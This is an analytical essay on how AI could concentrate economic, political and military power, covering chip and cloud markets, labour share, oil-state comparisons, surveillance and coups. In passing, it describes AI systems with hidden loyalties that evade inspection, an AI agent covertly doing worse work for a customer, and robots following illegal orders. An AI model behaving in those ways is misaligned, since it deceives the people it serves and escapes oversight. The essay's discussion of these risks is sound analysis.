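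Developers who want open-weight models mostly go to Hugging Face, a platform with more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

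### What the index leaves out

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would join the dominant chip designer to the main source of open-weight models, but it would not change the index in either market because the two companies do not compete. If Amazon and Google merged their cloud businesses, the cloud index would rise by 832 points (2 × 26 × 16).

Chains of ownership can also hide control. Carvalho imagines an investor who buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho wants regulators to map these networks and ask how much of the whole economy one person or organisation controls.

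The index also treats firms as independent even when one government can give them all the same order. The five largest owners of AI compute are American. If their combined 71% share were split equally, they would add about 1,000 points to the index as separate companies, but 5,041 if they acted as one under government orders. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

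### Who can refuse, for how long, and to whom

A large share becomes power when its holder can withhold something and make the refusal hurt. Three questions help to judge that:

- Who can refuse supply? This may be the seller, the seller's own suppliers, or a government with authority over either.
- How long would a replacement take? A customer who can switch in a week has little to fear, whatever the seller's market share.
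- Could the refusal be imposed on a government? A state can usually compel a company on its own territory, so a company that could refuse its own government would have an unusual degree of power.

Market shares often don't show how hard a supplier is to replace. Cloud services have the lowest index in the table, yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If one of these companies cut off a laboratory, the laboratory would have to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere during a shortage. Replacing TSMC would take years, because rivals would have to build new factories. A company as large as Google can replace Nvidia, but Google has been designing its own chips for more than a decade.

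Replacing a model is usually quicker, though not for every customer. Carvalho describes a firm that has cut its staff and reorganised its work around AI. Its supplier can then raise prices and take much of the gain, and if the leading suppliers act together, the firm can only switch to a worse model. A supplier could also punish a customer covertly, for example by having an AI agent do slightly worse work for it, which the customer would find hard to prove.

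Export controls cut off most of the world from Claude Fable 5 even though Anthropic ranked only third in compute among the five laboratories, which shows how little market share can matter. The US government imposed the controls, so it held the power to refuse access at least as much as Anthropic did.

A replacement for Fable 5 was probably not far off. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open-weight models have been about four months behind the leading closed models since January 2026, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Foreign users could also have turned to OpenAI or Google in the meantime, unless the US government had restricted those companies too. Most businesses can tolerate a four-month lag, but it could matter a great deal to someone defending a bank or a power grid against attackers who have the better model.

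Foreign governments could not overturn the refusal, because none of them could compel an American company to supply them. But Anthropic could not stop its own government from restricting its sales. The power over other countries was real but fell well short of extreme concentration, because their loss was temporary and other suppliers existed.

Carvalho expects the line between company and government to blur. In his scenario, governments that need growth and fear China fund a few favoured laboratories, exempt them from ordinary regulation and guard their models as military secrets. Asking whether the company or the government could refuse the other's demands would then make little sense, and neither would act as a check on the other.

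### The case that competition is working

At least five well-funded American companies develop frontier AI, and Chinese competitors release strong models that anyone can download. Carvalho, who fears concentration of power, thought that DeepSeek had made it much less likely. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V3 model for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what American companies had spent on comparable models. If advanced AI becomes cheap to develop and run, no company can threaten a country by withholding it.

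OpenAI's accounts also show that it is not collecting monopoly profits. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $40 billion, so it depends on investors who could stop funding it.

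This is good evidence that nobody has a monopoly on models today. It is weaker evidence about the future, because companies often accept losses to win a market, and those that run out of money tend to sell themselves to rivals that still have it. John Dinsdale, an analyst quoted by Haranas, expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle for profits and some to merge. The four-month gap also covers only released models.

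Competition between laboratories has not made the whole supply chain competitive. While OpenAI was losing money, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, on data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, more than ten times OpenAI's total revenue. TSMC's average prices rose in the second quarter of 2026, and so did Samsung's for advanced chips. Open-weight models weaken the laboratories much more than they weaken Nvidia or TSMC, because even a free model needs chips to run on. They may even help Nvidia, since everyone who runs a model independently needs hardware.

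Carvalho adds that profits could end up with whoever owns the products. In the late 1990s investors expected Cisco, which supplied equipment for the internet, to earn the largest profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did better. A company with a successful AI product could grow faster than they did, because it would need few new staff.

### Could concentration itself keep growth slow?

Carvalho warns that without measures to limit concentration, there may be no AI-driven growth take-off, and GDP could even shrink. If he is right, a company could take over much of the economy with AI without producing a boom, and slow growth could be a symptom of concentrated power. He presents this as a tail risk and does not model it, but his essay contains four mechanisms that could cause it.

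Carvalho argues that a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to innovate and more reason to block newcomers. This argument draws on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, who found that some market power encourages innovation but too large a lead discourages it.

An AI supplier's power to raise prices can also deter worthwhile investment. Suppose a firm could spend $10 million reorganising around AI and save $15 million. If it expects its supplier to raise prices later and take half the savings, it would keep only $7.5 million, less than the project costs, so it does not invest. The economy loses a net gain of $5 million, and nobody sees the loss because the project never happened.

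Economic statistics could also miss some output. A rich family might convert its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its houses. The family would sell nothing, so little of this output would appear in GDP or the tax base. Human skill could also decline. If an AI outperforms 85% of programmers, fewer students will learn programming, and the next generation will be worse at it even if the AI never improves.

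Of the mechanisms the essay describes, only weaker innovation and higher prices depend on a few companies controlling AI. Families could supply themselves, and students could stop learning, even if fifty laboratories competed. The claim that monopoly suppresses growth is therefore narrower than the essay's overall warning and easier to test.

If monopoly were the cause of slow growth, the price of a given level of AI capability should stop falling while the leading suppliers' profits rise. Firms that hold back from adopting AI should cite the fear of being tied to one supplier. Adoption should be slower in industries with a single practical supplier than in similar industries with several. Progress at the frontier should slow after one laboratory takes a clear lead, and speed up when a rival catches up. The bottlenecks that Korinek and colleagues describe would keep growth slow even with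 low prices and many suppliers.

So far the evidence fits bottlenecks better. Monopoly power is most visible in chips, where Nvidia's margins must make AI more expensive. But total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would be unlikely if a monopolist were restricting output to keep prices up. Carvalho's argument applies mainly to AI laboratories, which are losing a lot of money and have only short leads over their competitors.

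Progress at the frontier might slow even if the top laboratories compete fiercely. They have expanded partly by taking a growing share of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI expects that this share could become much larger within a few years. Once they can no longer increase their share, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply of chips. Prices and profit margins would therefore be better evidence of monopoly than the pace of new models.

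## How to judge whether workers and taxpayers are losing political weight

Companies that control chips or models have power over their customers. Most people have some power of their own, because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. AI could erode it in four steps:

1. AI does some of the work that people used to do.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of capital, such as machines, data centres and company shares.
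3. The state gets more of its revenue from a few large payers.
4. Rulers have less reason to heed everyone else.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. A firm might replace its clerks and pass the savings on to customers, and a state that depends on company taxes might still answer to voters. Evidence that income is moving to owners therefore does not by itself show that workers are losing political weight.

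### Falling behind at 2% growth

Suppose output grows by 2% a year for 20 years while the labour share falls steadily from 50% to 35%.

| | Start | After 20 years | Total change | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 149 | 49% | 2.0% |
| Labour income | 50 | 52 | 4% | 0.2% |
| All other income | 50 | 97 | 93% | 3.3% |

Growth statistics would look normal, and workers could even become poorer. Hours worked in American business outside farming have grown by 0.4% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If that rate continued, hourly pay would be about 4% lower after 20 years. The labour share falls just as far in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but growth there is too fast to overlook.

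The government's revenue would shift from workers to owners more slowly than income would. If it taxes wages at 30% and other income at 15%, workers supply two-thirds of its revenue at the start and still supply just over half after 20 years. Total revenue would fall from 22.5% of output to about 20%, so the government would want to raise more from owners and might start to worry about offending them, but it would still depend heavily on workers' taxes.

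The number of payers also matters. A government is much more vulnerable to threats to move abroad if half its revenue comes from five companies than if it comes from millions of shareholders. Tax authorities could publish the share of revenue that comes from the ten largest payers, which would track the third step much better than the labour share does.

### Where the labour share stands

Employee compensation was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) describes this as the first time the share has been below half since 1929.

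The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a narrower measure that leaves out farms, government and non-profit organisations. On that measure the labour share was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Since then it has fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year, a little over half the pace in the example above.

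The fall may have sped up recently. Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* gives 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, which would mean a drop of 0.8 points in a year. But the Bureau has since revised its data, so the two figures may not be comparable. It first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, and it must have revised that upwards, because it now calls the later figure of 53.0% the record low. Changes of less than a point over a few quarters are also weak evidence.

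AI cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share since 2000. The share averaged 55.6% in the 2020s up to late 2025, so about three-quarters of the fall came too early for generative AI to have contributed much. Researchers have blamed the decline of unions, China's economic rise and technological change, according to *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice* (Hyatt, 2026). Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers' Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) blames the erosion of worker power over decades. These explanations could all be partly right. If AI were now the main cause, the labour share should be falling fastest in the industries that use AI most, and employers there should be cutting hours.

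AI can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. Nvidia's quarterly profit of $65.3 billion comes to about $261 billion a year, a little under 1% of American output. If all of it counts as American income, it is enough to lower the national labour share from 50.0% to about 49.6%.

Hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so employers in general have not started to do without workers. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% while output per hour rose by 2.1%, so the labour share, which is the share of output that goes to workers, fell. But workers' leverage depends on what would happen if they stopped working, so a better measure of it is how long a company or ministry can keep running through a strike. If AI lets employers sit out strikes that used to force a settlement within days, workers have lost leverage even if their pay hasn't changed.

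### Why rulers listen

Economists and political scientists disagree about why rulers pay attention to ordinary people. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson trace democracy to the threat of revolt. An elite facing an uprising can use force or promise to share its wealth, but people have little reason to trust a promise that the elite can break once the threat passes. Giving people the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can keep demanding their share. The theory also explains some coups. The more voters tax the rich, the more the rich stand to gain from ending democracy, so a fall in labour's share of income could put democracy at risk by making redistribution more expensive for owners.

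Industrialisation strengthened the threat of revolt, because factories gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel argued that automation could reverse this by taking away workers' economic power and then their political power. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reply that the ability to destroy things can give people power even if nobody needs them to produce anything. AI might spread that ability, for example by helping people to engineer viruses. Trammell and Patel hope for a system that gives people enough power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. That hope is optimistic, because any government would try hard to take such weapons away, and most people would want it to.

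Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues developed, starts from the number of supporters a leader needs. The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with $1 billion to spend can give $1 million each to a coalition of 1,000 generals and officials. A coalition of 10 million voters would get only $100 each, so a leader who depends on them does better to spend the money on things everyone can use, such as schools and roads.

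The two theories imply different risks from AI. If democracy depends on the threat of revolt, it weakens when workers can no longer disrupt production. If it depends on the size of the winning coalition, people who produce nothing still have political weight as long as leaders need their votes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that leaders with oil or aid money can restrict the freedoms that help opponents organise without losing that income, because it doesn't depend on a productive workforce. Revenue from AI might let leaders do the same.

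### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its argument on a comparison with oil. In a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, rulers earn little from educating people or keeping them healthy, because producing oil takes only a small workforce. Drago and Laine expect the same incentives wherever AI companies supply most of the state's revenue. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, since oil runs out and oil producers still need people for other work.

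A proposed warning sign is a rich country's government coming to rely on corporate taxes as heavily as oil states rely on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is a successful democracy, so a country could pass the 30% mark without its people losing control of the government.

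Oman and Equatorial Guinea also show how much outcomes can vary among oil-rich autocracies. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each country a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine, who cite it, answer that rulers with advanced AI could spot and suppress such threats.

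Researchers also have many oil-producing countries to study. Michael Ross prompted much of this research with a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries relying more on fuel exports were less democratic, according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

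Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They thought earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with other differences between countries, so they followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They compared graphs of resource income and democracy for 53 countries that relied on resources. More resource wealth went with less democracy in 8 countries and more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no resource curse in statistical models covering 163 countries.

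Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found two problems with Haber and Menaldo's analysis. First, Haber and Menaldo had noticed that oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil had become more democratic by a much larger margin. Second, their analysis had pooled two very different periods. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries with little or no oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

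Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept terms that gave governments more. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They say they cannot prove that this shift caused the change, because good data on nationalisation are lacking.

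Oil income has a small average effect on democracy. Over five years, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by about 1 point if the change in oil's effect dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Among the countries that kept producing oil after 1984, oil accounts for about 3% of the changes in their scores. These averages probably understate the effect on dictatorships, since they include democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm on average. The effect was also almost five times as large over five years as over one, so checking only year by year would miss most of it.

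Smith and Waldner doubt that the curse is general even after 1980. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Mexico and Indonesia. They find the curse almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. In their view, the small oil principalities there are a biased sample, and the evidence for a curse disappears after correcting for that. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

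AI income looks large enough to matter by the standards of this research. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone is about $1,250 a year per American, or roughly $800 in the 2007 dollars that Andersen and Ross use. But most of that money goes to private shareholders, much as oil profits went to foreign companies before the 1970s, when the curse was absent. On this evidence, AI revenue would become more dangerous if a government took over the companies or claimed most of their profits. Voters who ask the state to take AI profits for the public could create the same problem, unless they also keep control of how the state spends the money.

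Private ownership may not be complete protection, though. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states, where private companies own the oil and coal, using data going back to the late 1920s. According to Smith and Waldner, states with more income from these fuels remained democracies but had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, which made incumbents safer.

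Institutions that limit a ruler's power also seem to help. Masi et al. (2024) found that resource income weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, but not in countries with institutional constraints on executive power. So the oil comparison gives more reason to worry about China or the Gulf states than about established democracies.

The comparison with oil states could mislead in either direction. Oil keeps its value in the ground, but an AI model can lose its lead within months, so its owner has to keep investing and cannot simply collect rent. Oil also can't do the work of a soldier or a tax inspector, so rulers of oil states still need many people to carry out their orders, while rulers with advanced AI may need far fewer.

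### Whether large fortunes would keep growing faster

Owners' share of income matters more for power if a few families own most of the capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can do all work.

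The argument depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If capital per worker doubles and technology stays the same, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is multiplied by 2^((σ−1)/σ). If capital starts with 40% of income and σ = 0.5, its share falls to 25%, because each extra machine is worth much less when there aren't enough people to use it. If σ = 2, its share rises to about 49%.

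When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1, saving by the rich is self-limiting because it lowers returns and raises wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. They expect AI to change that. If machines can do everything, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

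Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which 42% of Americans did not own in 2022. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

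The gap could also keep widening. If a rich family's fortune grows at 5% a year after spending and a poorer family's at 3%, a tenfold gap becomes 26-fold in 50 years. Some of the best investments are already closed to small savers. Privately held firms had 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and have 19% today. Many AI start-ups are privately held.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but disputes that it would reach 100%. It would reach 100% if people had no advantage left in any task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit. Capital can keep growing this way only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and pay savers a return, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's hardware obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30%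 of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the next machine must always earn at least 33% of its price a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

That is a good objection to the most extreme outcome, but workers could lose most of their bargaining power even with 20% of national income still going to wages. Timing is a bigger problem for Trammell and Patel's claim as a warning about the near future, because they assume full automation and expect interest rates many times higher than 5%, which would hardly be compatible with ordinary growth. In the smooth-growth scenario, their argument about unequal access to good investments still applies, but rising wages would continue to offset some of the effect.

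### New jobs, pensions and votes

Earlier machines replaced many jobs, and people found new ones. Trammell and Patel agree that this could continue if the economy still needs people for some important goods and services. Spending would then shift towards whatever people still do, and labour's share of income could even rise.

Early employment data are mixed. Fortune reports that American employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, and that unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.4% over the year to December. But hours worked have risen slightly since then, and nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on employment at their firm. Hiring can slow for many reasons, including lower immigration. To attribute the slowdown to AI, researchers would need to show that hiring fell more in jobs AI can do than in similar jobs it cannot.

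Pensions and savings give many workers a share of the profits, but in the 20-year example this would help them only slightly. If a household started with 90% of its income from work and 10% from capital, and each part grew in line with the national total, its income would rise by about 13% while output rose by 49%. Savers also usually leave fund managers to vote their shares, so they have little say in how the companies they partly own are run, though broader ownership could change that.

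Workers' votes are the best reason to expect them to keep political weight. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they turn out to vote. Trammell and Patel think automation would make redistribution easier, since a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. Economic Forces warns that before automation reaches that point, capital taxes could lower wages, because savers might invest less and leave workers with less equipment.

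80,000 Hours worries that very fast progress could make elections too infrequent to have much influence. This is less of a concern if the economy changes slowly, because voters would have several elections in which to respond to a falling labour share. The pensioner example is limited because pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children. Nobody has yet seen how a democracy treats its voters when it needs hardly any of them to work. Elections also protect people only if losing incumbents leave office, which can depend on whether soldiers and police would refuse to keep them there.

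## How to judge whether armed force and policing still need many people's cooperation

AI could replace many of the soldiers, police officers and officials who might refuse to keep a defeated president in office, and economic statistics might not show the change. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself) puts the department's civilian and military staff at three million. That is a little under 2% of the American workforce, so replacing half of them would affect less than 1% of workers. The usual productivity figures also leave out government.

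### Why force has needed consent

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side. Suppose a coup succeeds if 60 of an army's 100 units stand aside. If every commander expects 70 others to stand aside, they all will, even if 90 of them dislike the plotters. Plotters therefore hurry to seize the broadcasting station and announce that they already control the country. Generals have an advantage over junior officers because they can call the other commanders together and make success look certain.

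AI-controlled units would follow whoever had the authority to command them, not whichever side seemed to be winning. A lieutenant could no longer sway them with a radio broadcast, which would make coups from below harder. But a head of state who already commanded the machines would have fewer officers to persuade.

Ordinary people also depend on soldiers being willing to refuse orders. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Non-violent campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected. Large crowds encourage defection, partly because police officers may have friends and relatives in them. But some defections probably happen because a campaign is already winning, since Singh's account implies that soldiers also defect when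 they think the government is about to fall.

### What the end of mass armies did to taxes and votes

Armies once needed a large part of the population. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that transport and communications technology largely determined how many soldiers a state could use. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Trains removed that limit, and states could field up to 10% of their people. Satellites, computers and better guidance later let states hit distant targets precisely, which made huge armies less useful.

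Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Onorato and colleagues found no significant jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. They also found that countries with more railway track mobilised more people and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer, after allowing for population, income and political system. The railway result is more reliable, because governments seldom built extra track because they expected a war, whereas countries that already wanted smaller armies may have bought missiles for that reason.

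Governments that needed mass armies seem to have given people something in return. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the rich. In other work, Scheve and Stasavage argue that voters saw heavy taxes on the rich as fair compensation for conscription. Others make a similar argument about voting rights. Britain gave almost all men the vote in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam.

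The decades since 1970 are a partial test of what happens when a state needs fewer soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate has fallen from about 70% to 37%. But no democracy among the great powers took the vote away from people it no longer needed in the army. People who are no longer needed as soldiers may therefore lose some redistribution long before they lose political rights. Those states still needed workers and police officers, however, so we can't tell from this period what would happen if AI replaced them too.

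### Counting the people who must obey

One way to compare governments is to count how many people, per thousand governed, must obey for the government to keep control. A person counts if the work they do would stop without people like them. Payrolls give only a rough upper limit on this number, because a ruler might manage with a fraction of the staff.

In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people. Suppose half of the full-time staff spent their time reading letters, listening to calls and compiling files, and AI took over 90% of that work. Then suppose phones, cameras and commercial data also replaced 90% of the informants. Both assumptions are illustrative.

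| Organisation | People | Per thousand governed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass army at the highest levels of mobilisation | 10% of the population | 100 |
| Stasi, 1989 | 280,000 | 17.1 |
| Stasi with automated file review | 239,000 | 14.6 |
| Stasi with automated file review and few informants | 69,000 | 4.2 |
| US Department of War, 2026 | 3 million | About 9 |

Automating file review would reduce the number of people involved by only about 15%, because most of them were informants. Replacing the informants would reduce it much more. AI could also expand surveillance enormously without changing the headcount, by reading every letter where officers had time for only a few. An assessment should therefore record how many people a service watches as well as how many it employs.

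A smaller staff is cheaper to keep loyal. An annual bonus of $10,000 each would cost $2.8 billion for 280,000 people but only $690 million for 69,000. But each remaining employee would have more leverage, because a few technicians could shut down a system that used to need thousands of clerks, so a ruler would presumably choose those technicians very carefully.

The Stasi's numbers don't include most of the people who would have had to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police, soldiers and militia members stood ready. The government had files on its opponents, but too few officials were still willing to have them shot, and nobody ordered an attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

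### What facial recognition did in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of local unrest in China with records of purchases by local police. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

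Police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest. Comparing places with more and less of this technology would not show whether it reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. Weather that usually encourages unrest did so less in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern places having less unrest.

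Police agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards more skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a police force needs, but it is only an early sign, because hiring fewer staff is a much smaller change than running a police force without them.

The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, an AI firm was producing 48.6% more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy this technology from China, especially in years when they faced unrest. A government can therefore benefit without having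 its own AI industry.

Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their measure of unrest also relies on news reports, so some of the apparent decline could come from tighter censorship in the places with the most surveillance. But the study covers a period before police could use today's language models to read messages and summarise files, so it may understate what a police force could do now.

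### Which routes to a coup need extraordinary AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what happens when AI can replace the people a ruler depends on. They identify three risk factors: AI staff loyal to a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to AI that would help someone seize power. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than anything available when they wrote.

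Of these risks, exclusive access depends most on extraordinary AI. A general gains little from a planning system slightly better than his opponents'. He would need one that could design new weapons or take over military computers before anyone could respond, and that almost no one else could match. An intelligence explosion might create such a gap, but ordinary progress probably wouldn't while rivals are about four months behind, unless a developer or government kept much better systems to itself.

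Loyal AI could replace human staff gradually. AI only has to be as good as a clerk to replace the one who draws up a list of protesters. Forethought considers more complete replacement, including robots that fully replace soldiers, which do not exist yet. But a leader wouldn't need to replace everyone. If coups are coordination games, it might be enough to replace the units whose refusal would encourage others to refuse, such as those guarding the capital. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

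AI systems might also be secretly loyal to someone other than their official owner. This would become dangerous once important institutions relied on these systems and inspectors could not detect the hidden loyalty.

Much also depends on whose orders the machines put first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival country hurriedly buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. That could happen without an intelligence explosion if ordinary military competition led armies to buy carelessly.

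### When the supplier refuses

When AI does the work of an analyst or an officer, the company that supplies it may object to uses that the analyst or officer might have refused. Anthropic objected to such uses in its dispute with the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

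In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. His memorandum, the Department of War's AI strategy, described military AI as a race in which moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree to the wording. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions.

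Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to provide AI for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and that such weapons may one day be vital to national defence. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable to power them, and that they could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A government could then do much of what the Stasi did through informants, without having to recruit any.

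The Department argued that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that a hostile supplier might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to its limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that a supplier may criticise the government or turn down its business, but creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. There is also a serious democratic argument for the Department's position, since voters can remove a president and change the law but have no vote over who runs a company.

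On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation as a supply-chain risk on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Because Hegseth had used two different laws, the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that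 the majority found it reasonable to worry that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

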